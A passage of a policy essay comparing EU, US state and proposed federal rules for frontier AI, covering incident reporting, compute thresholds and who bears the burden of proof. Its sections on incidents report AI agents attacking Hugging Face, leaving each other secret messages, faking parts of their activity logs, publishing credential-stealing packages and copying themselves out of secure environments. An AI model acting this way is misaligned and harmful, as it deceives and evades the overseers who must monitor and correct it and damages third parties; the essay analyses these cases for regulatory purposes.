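OpenAI reported it anyway. The Commission had already said in its guidelines that it also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies itself out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice has similar wording. Neither document binds companies or courts, and the wording could refer only to attacks on a model. The Institute argues that it also covers attacks by a model, partly because a model that copies itself out is the attacker.

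Another difficulty was that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July while the incident was under way. The Institute thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural trigger for the duty to report. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act didn't apply.

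Two other incidents suggest that this matters in practice. In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute doesn't accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, but suggests that uncertainty about the duty to report may be part of the explanation.

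The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the matching duty for high-risk systems as an early warning system. The definition works badly for that purpose, because an attack that happens to do no physical damage can be just as good a warning as one that does.

The Institute wants the AI Office to amend its guidelines so that they clearly cover attacks by models, and near misses that reveal a material increase in risk. It also suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do. Officials could do much of this without new legislation. Covering models that companies use only internally is harder, because it is unclear whether the Act allows it.

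In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It wouldn't have needed to ask all of this if the reporting duty had worked well.

### Whether the technical documents are flexible

Defenders of the Act's design usually argue that AI changes quickly, so lawmakers should set general duties and leave the details to documents that others can update. The incident guidelines support this, since the Commission could add cybersecurity breaches without amending the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, maintained in October 2026 that the Act was enough to deal with autonomous AI agents. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised the Act's enforcement and companies' weak measures against losing control of their models.

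The harmonised standards are weak evidence for the defence, because they were supposed to keep the law up to date and so far the law has been easier to change than they have. Lawmakers finished the Omnibus less than eight months after the Commission proposed it, while the standards bodies took 41 months from the Commission's request to get one standard with legal effect. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for a standard to four years, about the time that had passed since ChatGPT's release. Guidelines and codes are quicker to write, but companies can reject them.

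The main objection to the design is that it lets private bodies make political decisions. Someone has to decide how many good applicants a recruitment tool may wrongly reject, and voters can't remove a standards committee or easily follow its work. According to the AI Standards Hub, understanding the drafts used to require insider access to meetings or piecing together fragments of the minutes. The German edition of the risk management draft costs at least €173.40, although the EU's highest court ruled in 2024, in a case about toys and chemicals, that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards.

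On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about the development of EU standards for AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman had received a complaint after campaigners questioned the Commission about the standards committee's transparency rules and mix of experts.

The standards bodies can answer that the process is more open than this suggests. Anyone with an interest can comment on a draft, and trade unions and consumer groups take part. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer group ANEC reports that its experts worked on EN 18286 from the start. Commission officials attend the meetings, and no standard gains legal effect until the Commission reviews it.

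These safeguards are probably enough for a standard on logging, where most of the choices are technical. They are weaker for decisions about how much harm to accept. The UK Parliament made that decision itself when it set careful human drivers as the benchmark for automated vehicles. EU lawmakers could have done something similar for at least some of the uses on their list, for example by requiring a recruitment tool to make no more mistakes than a competent recruiter.

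## State laws that let AI developers write their own safety standard

EU officials can challenge the risk limits that AI developers set for themselves. California, New York and Illinois leave more to the companies. Each state requires large developers to publish a safety framework, like the ones that companies send to the EU's AI Office, and to follow it. But none of the three laws sets a minimum for how strict the limits must be.

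### California tries a duty of care

In late August 2024 the California legislature passed a tougher bill, state senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to keep them from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as a chemical attack with mass casualties. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists other strict provisions, including yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

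"Reasonable care" is an open standard from the law of negligence. Courts often decide what it requires by looking at what careful people in the same trade do. If a patient sues a surgeon, for example, other surgeons testify about how they would have operated. AI developers had no comparable practice in 2024. The first safety frameworks were about a year old, and companies were still deciding what to put in them. The bill required developers to consider industry best practices and official guidance, but little of either existed.

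In *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that the bill relied on "the notoriously wonky concept of reasonableness" and assumed a government committee could choose the right safety measures. These complaints are somewhat inconsistent, because a duty of reasonable care leaves most of the choice of measures to the developer.

Courts can also apply the standard where a trade has no good custom. In the 1932 case of the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*, an American appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges that sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the forecast. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but the judges thought they should have. A court could reason the same way about an AI company that skipped a cheap safeguard known to work. But the judges in 1932 knew what a radio did and what it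 cost. Many AI safeguards are too new for a court to know how well they work, so developers might not have learned what SB 1047 required until after a disaster.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight of California's members of Congress had written to him calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical". According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade group CCIA, Newsom objected that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. He also warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as those the bill covered. A year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold.

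### Publish a framework, then follow it

*California SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It imposes no duty of reasonable care, no audits and no shutdown requirement. Legislators wrote in its findings that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but the state can't fine developers for ignoring a finding.

New York lawmakers also scaled back their requirements. An earlier version of the RAISE Act required audits, while the version passed in 2025 required "reasonable" safety protocols. According to KPMG, the governor negotiated amendments to align the Act with California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires audits. Dunne (2026) thinks the three laws look deliberately coordinated, with California supplying the transparency rules, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audits. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed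 similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, though Congress could still override them all.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

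The main definitions are much the same in all three states. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

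- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

These definitions are more precise than anything in the EU's account of systemic risk. State lawmakers decided which harms count and how large they must be, but left developers to decide how to measure the risk and how much to accept.

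A framework normally deals with both through capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives an example of how to test whether a model has reached one. A company asks novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measures how much better the group with the model does.

### What a state can enforce

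Suppose a company's framework forbids it to release a model that at least doubles the novices' success rate unless certain safeguards are in place. If its model triples the rate and the company releases it without those safeguards, the Illinois attorney general can sue the company for breaking its own framework. The attorney general can also sue if the company makes a misleading statement about its tests.

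But if the company had set the limit at a fourfold increase, the release would have been legal. The company could also raise the limit from twofold to fourfold after seeing the result. Illinois requires a company to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so the public might not learn of the change until after the release. The transparency report released with the model must summarise the risk assessment, which would give outsiders a chance to notice. They could complain, but the attorney general would have no obvious ground to object to the new limit.

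*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a developer could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and still comply with California's law. No large company is likely to publish that, since customers, employees and journalists would read it. A vague framework is more likely, and it would be almost as hard to enforce.

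The fines are also small. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU could fine the same company at least 15 times as much.

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied with its own framework. This should make it much easier to catch a company that ignores it. But *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that the audits check companies against "their own standards", so an auditor who thinks a fourfold increase is a reckless limit can't fail the company for choosing it.

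### The 10^26 threshold

All of these duties depend on a count of computer operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Illinois counts the same way. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25, and the model isn't covered. If it then uses another 2 × 10^25 on an update, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, and the updated model is covered.

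This is a sensible way to count, but it no longer catches many of the models that lawmakers had in mind. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that this figure includes training after the first run, so even the states' broad counting rule doesn't cover these models.

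The computing threshold worked as a proxy for capability only while the most capable models also used the most computing. Some of them no longer do, so the threshold is now clearly misspecified.

The required frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports cover only frontier models, so a smaller model is exempt even if its developer is very large. In Illinois, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with smaller models. A developer that also has a frontier model must still register with the state, publish a framework and hire an auditor, but the framework only has to cover the frontier model. If a developer has never trained or started to train a frontier model, the law doesn't apply to it at all. Ordinary negligence law would still apply in every case.

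The commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the company and its strongest models are still covered. Outsiders can't easily check, because developers usually keep their training figures secret. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no existing model met the threshold, which it calls several orders of magnitude too high, while the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* states that the threshold captured three models. A company has to count its own operations, and the Illinois registration form must include its addresses, owners and contacts but not necessarily its operation counts.

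The simplest fix is to lower the computing threshold. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objects that this would impose costs on smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)), but the state laws' $500 million revenue test would exempt most of them from the heavier duties. A better objection is that a lower threshold would also become outdated. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, they would offset a tenfold reduction in the threshold in about two years.

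Another possible proxy is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that developers agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. Loss has an advantage over counting operations because it reflects better methods as well as more computing. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

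Illinois would need new legislation to change the threshold in any of these ways, and the other states probably would too, whereas the European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without going back to lawmakers.

### An attack outside the reporting rules

The first big test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

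This is because, under the incident definition, a developer has to report only deception by a model and three kinds of event that involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with the model that injures someone, a loss of control that injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and no one has suggested that the damage reached $1 billion. A California State Assembly analysis shows that late amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The EU's definition has a similar flaw.

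OpenAI might have had to report the attack as deception. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The rule exempts evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but this evaluation tested hacking skill, and OpenAI hadn't asked the agents to deceive its staff. The law contains no test for whether risk has "materially" increased, so that is a matter of judgement, and state officials apparently thought it hadn't.

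Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gives a different explanation. According to IT之家, he thinks relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the attack uncovered. He also acknowledged that Anthropic can't access other developers' training figures, so it isn't clear how he knows.

Wiener claimed that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That bill would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no harm followed, and the attack fits that description much better. But SB 1047 used the same compute threshold, so if McCandlish is right about the models involved, it would have missed the attack too.

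OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has since asked that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A more useful amendment would cover near misses, including attacks by models below the threshold.

### When a company follows its own standard

A company may follow its framework even when the fine for breaking it is small. If a developer shelved a finished model because it fell short of the company's own safety standard, the developer would lose a product launch in a very competitive market. That decision would show that a standard can restrain the company that wrote it.

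If a developer held back a model under its own standard, that would be weak evidence that the state laws work. A $1 million fine hardly matters next to the value of a new model, and the developer might have other reasons to be careful, such as fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. The public is also more likely to hear about a model that a company holds back than about one that passed because the limit was loose.

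Outsiders also need to be able to tell whether a model met the standard. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats a safety framework as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so a company infers it from test scores and other signs, then assigns the model to a safety level. This works only if the levels track the real risk and two competent assessors would assign the same model to the same level.

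Kasirzadeh doubted that the first version of Anthropic's framework could pass either test. It left the higher safety levels largely undefined. It relied heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour but may be less inventive than real attackers. Nobody was accountable if the company assigned a dangerous model too low a safety level. The framework defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused" by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without justifying the numbers.

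Anthropic has since revised the framework, and the state laws address some of these problems. Their harm thresholds are far lower, at 50 people or $1 billion. A model need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so indirect causes can count. But developers still decide which test results put a model on which level. Illinois doesn't punish an honest mistake if the developer followed its framework and its public statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

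### Transparency as a way to gather evidence

Supporters of these laws generally accept that nobody knows yet what the right limits are. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned experts to recommend another approach. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), calls its approach "trust but verify". It argues that developers should design the safety practices because they know the most about their models, but that they should disclose their evidence so that others can check it. Its historical examples include tobacco companies, which knew about the dangers of smoking well before they admitted them.

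The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to carrying out this approach, describes an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure rules are meant to reduce both risks, because they do little damage if they are wrong and produce information for better rules later. AEI, which had strongly criticized SB 1047, makes a similar case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws. It calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

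This is a good argument for starting with disclosure. Published frameworks could also give courts the settled practice they lacked in 2024. If every other large developer tests for a danger before release, a company that doesn't will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. The Illinois law leaves existing rights to sue intact.

California has had its law for almost a year, but the most important evidence has come from elsewhere. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack and chose the outside investigators, who agreed to look at only 18 days of activity and not to assess whether the company's safeguards had worked. Anthropic published its computing figures voluntarily. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Large developers must send the state a summary of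 the risks from models they use internally, but these summaries are confidential, so the public can't judge how useful they are.

The FDA got better evidence from drug companies after 1962 because it could keep a drug off the market until it was satisfied with the evidence. State officials can't keep a model off the market this way, and a developer that submits a summary with few details loses very little.

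Even a developer that cooperates with outside evaluators may withhold important evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

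Illinois auditors will have a legal right to see unredacted documents, but a company can remove trade secrets from the audit report before the state or the public reads it. The audit requirement starts in January 2028, and the state agency's first report, which can recommend changes to the law, is due a year later.

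## US federal proposals for testing and blocking frontier models

State officials can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but they can't keep its model off the market. In the summer of 2026 the federal government in effect kept a model off the market, although Congress had never passed a law defining when a model is too dangerous to release. Members of Congress have since proposed several such laws, which differ considerably on who has to prove what.

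### The June executive order

President Trump set up the federal testing programme on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He had planned to sign an order in May but postponed it because he feared it would slow American companies in the race with China. The May version gave officials up to 90 days to review a model before release, and the final version cut this to 30, according to *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Michigan Public, 2026).

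The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order sets no compute threshold, so a small model that is very good at hacking can qualify. In this respect the order is better designed than the state laws, whose threshold of 10^26 operations now misses many leading models.

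Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". Officials help choose those partners. The benchmarks deal only with hacking. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, already had voluntary agreements to test models for biological and chemical dangers as well.

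The White House order doesn't specify what happens if testers have concerns about a model. It states that its testing section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order to sue. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" but don't have to publish the criteria or the results.

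### How the government withheld Claude Fable

*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), a July article for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes what happened to Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Anthropic said it had tested Fable with government officials, who assured the company that the model was safe. The company then widened access to Fable and a related model, Mythos. Another company claimed there was a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards.

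The White House responded with export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. The government lifted the controls some weeks later, after private talks with the White House. Fable came back with new safeguards that limited its abilities and passed more requests to weaker models. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

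Londoño complained that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". He said that the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and produced no report from expert evaluators, and that the public learned of the jailbreak claim from the press.

Londoño blames the executive order for this, which is only partly fair. The government stopped Fable with export controls, a separate power, and the order's benchmarks weren't due until two weeks after he wrote. They might not have helped, because a hacking benchmark measures what a model can do, while the dispute over Fable was about whether its safeguards would stop people from using those abilities. But Londoño is right that taking part in government testing and receiving a favourable answer didn't protect Anthropic.

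In the order, the administration says it works with industry voluntarily and refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", which is hard to reconcile with the Fable episode. Outsiders can infer from the new safeguards that officials were worried about what users could get the model to do, but another developer couldn't tell from this how strong its own safeguards would have to be.

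### What changed after July

The government later produced a framework but kept it private. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in mid-October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

In October the President also created a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around the end of January 2027. The Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the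 newsletter Transformer.

Federal policy has become more demanding since July, but not much clearer. Outside auditors may produce better evidence about a model, but developers still have no public standard to compare that evidence with.

### Four proposals for a law

As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues note that none of them would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had circulated a fourth proposal. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had also discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

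Of the federal proposals, Anthropic's draft bill requires the government to prove the most before blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk" they found. The department would then have to ask a judge to block the release, according to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026).

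Some critics accused the company of trying to "dictate acceptable body counts", according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Neely answers that a threshold for blocking a model doesn't make smaller harms acceptable. This is right, since other laws would still apply to them. Hashim (2026) makes a stronger criticism in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, saying the draft would arguably make it legally harder for the government to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that Commerce would in effect be the only agency able to stop one.

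Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" it had been promoting since June. After the backlash, it promised to rewrite part of the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to defining acceptable risk. In the version that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, a developer has reduced the risk enough if the model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the likelihood and size of each. This test is close to the Supreme Court's account of a safe drug. The bill sets the same threshold for the size of a catastrophe as the state laws, but adds cyber weapons to the list of causes. Unlike California's law, it also treats any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt.

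Private verification organisations, rather than officials, would design the tests. They would apply for a federal licence and propose their own benchmarks and methods, along with a plan for keeping them up to date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license those whose plans were adequate. A verifier could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to be too risky. It could keep the licence if it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. These assessments would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

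Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports the bill, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". The July text is mostly consistent with this view, as it would require officials to review the rules on safety frameworks every year and the size thresholds every two years.

Under the July text, the regulator could only raise the bill's thresholds. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its drafters evidently expected ordinary models to eventually exceed that number. Covering the capable models that now fall below it would require a new act of Congress.

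According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of rules that differ by state. Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor, has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

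Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Models would be blocked by default, so the government wouldn't need to prove anything to keep one off the market. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

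The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release. The government would also write the safety standards the models must meet. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, which puts at least part of the burden on them.

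This bill also goes furthest in regulating development. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They consider the bill's timetable its biggest problem. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

| Proposal | What stops a model | Who has to persuade whom | Who fills in the standard |
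|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | An "imminent enumerated risk" | Commerce must persuade a judge | Evaluators, then the judge |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Probably an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as "present or impending" | The developer must satisfy a verifier | Verifiers, whose methods Commerce accepts |
| MONITOR Act | The lack of an approval | The developer must persuade the regulator | The regulator, with evidence from verifiers |
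| SAFE AI Act | Failing a government standard, or "a serious and immediate danger" | The developer must meet the standard, but the Commerce Secretary decides on emergencies | The government |

### One model under all four

Suppose a very large developer has a new model that breaks into a well-protected test network in 18 of 20 attempts. Nobody has used it to cause harm. Two teams of evaluators review the results. The first thinks criminals could use the model against banks and hospitals, and puts the chance of an attack causing $50 billion in damage in the next year at 5%. The second puts it at 1%, pointing out that nobody was actively defending the test network and that the model's safeguards refuse most hacking requests. Both teams expect the model to bring $1 billion in benefits over the year.

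Under Anthropic's draft, the first team might report an imminent risk, since a cyberattack is on the list and the damage would be far above $1 billion. Commerce would then have to convince a judge that a 5% chance over a year is "imminent", and the developer would call the second team as witnesses. The judge would probably let the release go ahead, because there would be no sign that anyone was planning an attack.

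Under the FRONTIER Act, the result would depend on which team was the verifier. The first team's expected loss is 5% of $50 billion, or $2.5 billion, which is more than the benefits, so the model fails. The second team's is $0.5 billion, so the model passes. If developers could choose their verifier, this one would prefer the second team. The risk of losing its licence should make a verifier more careful, but even if the first team is right, there is a 95% chance that no attack happens that year and the second team's mistake goes unnoticed. If the developer had trained the model with 9 × 10^25 operations, the July text wouldn't cover it.

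The MONITOR Act would probably delay the model's release, since officials who saw two expert teams disagree could ask for more tests before approving it. If the second team was right, a three-month delay would have cost about $250 million in lost benefits. Some of those benefits might have gone to the banks and hospitals, which could have used the model to find their own weaknesses.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the outcome would depend on the date. Once the standards were in force, one might prohibit a model from breaking into such a network in more than half its attempts. This model would fail, whatever the two teams thought the result meant, because officials would have settled that question when they wrote the standard. During the first 18 months, the government would mostly have to rely on its emergency power, and a disputed 5% risk is a weak case for "immediate danger", so the model might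 well go on sale.

Some of these differences arise because the safety concept is unsettled. If researchers could reliably measure the chance of an attack, the developer's choice of verifier would matter much less, and approval decisions would take less time. But the proposals could still lead to different outcomes. Even if everyone agreed that the chance was 5%, a judge could reasonably find that the risk wasn't imminent, while a regulator could reasonably refuse to approve the model. They would be applying different political decisions about how much risk to accept, which testing can't settle.

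The law's standard of proof matters as well as who bears the burden. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the first team is right and a 70% chance that the second team is. If the government has to show that the first team is more likely right than wrong, the government loses. If the developer has to show the same about the second team, the developer wins. The model goes on sale in both cases. Moving the burden to the developer changes the result only if the law also requires more certainty, such as 90%.

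### Whether officials should have discretion

The best argument for giving officials discretion is that they can act quickly. The FRONTIER Act's rules would have to go through public notice and comment, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors evidently thought most of their bill needed 18 months to set up. A model with a serious flaw could do a lot of damage in that time. Discretion also helps when threats change, since the NSA can revise its benchmarks to cover new hacking methods without waiting for Congress.

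The need for secrecy is a weaker argument, though not a bad one. If officials published their hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and hostile governments could learn which attacks American officials fear most. But the government could keep the tests secret and still say which abilities it tests for, roughly what level worries it, and what a developer must do about a bad result. Exam boards similarly keep their questions secret but publish the syllabus and the pass mark.

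Londoño argues that without such rules officials can punish companies they dislike, and that the temptation is especially strong with AI because AI produces speech. He thinks an "FDA for AI" would be a less serious mistake, because an agency acting under a statute would have to give public reasons and allow appeals.

Many safety advocates are more worried about the companies' influence. In September a coalition that included ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. It also wanted mandatory independent audits. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Developers therefore couldn't pay extra for a favorable result, but evaluators who want to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

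The government could avoid this by doing the tests itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a federal plan proposed by OpenAI, suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. An agency with too few staff would have to delay models or approve them without adequate testing.

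Companies can also go to court if they think officials have treated them unfairly, but this is a weak check on the current system because the executive order gives them nothing to enforce. Anthropic negotiated over Fable in private, and a company that will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model has good reason not to sue them. A statute would give judges a standard to apply, but they might defer to the regulator on a phrase as loose as "serious and immediate danger", as they did on "adequate protection" in nuclear law.

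A law could combine an emergency power with the court hearing in Anthropic's draft. Officials could hold a model back for 30 days if they gave written reasons, and would then have to persuade a judge to extend the block. In the case of the hacking model, the two teams could use those 30 days to repeat the test with people defending the network.

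## Whether lawmakers should wait for a settled concept

None of the federal bills would make Congress wait until researchers agree on what a safe AI model is. Some scholars think lawmakers should hold off on special rules for AI and let courts apply existing law. Others reply that developers will keep releasing models in the meantime.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) aims to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The dilemma gets worse when a technology changes faster than researchers can study it. By the end of 2025, coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that pace, by the time a three-year study came out, agents could handle tasks about 27 times as long as those they could handle when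 it began.

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at the University of Aston, described a version of this problem in 1980. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can predict what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. British MPs faced this problem with boilers in 1817, when factories already had thousands of them.

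Regulators can sometimes control a technology late, as when the FDA removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs long after they went on sale. But frontier AI may be harder to control than Collingridge's account suggests, because general-purpose AI had close to a billion users by early 2026 and researchers still couldn't predict its effects. If lawmakers wait, the technology may become harder to change before they learn much more about it.

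### Leaving AI to existing law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Dickinson argues for restraint. He thinks the old law of negligence, defective products, contract and fraud can deal with most harms from AI, because it concerns what people owe each other, whatever machines they use. If a self-driving car crashes because of a design flaw, for example, a court can apply the law on defective products. He also argues that legislators can't know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules for it, that large companies will shape those rules, and that agencies struggle to update them. He would let innovation go ahead unless it demonstrably causes harm.

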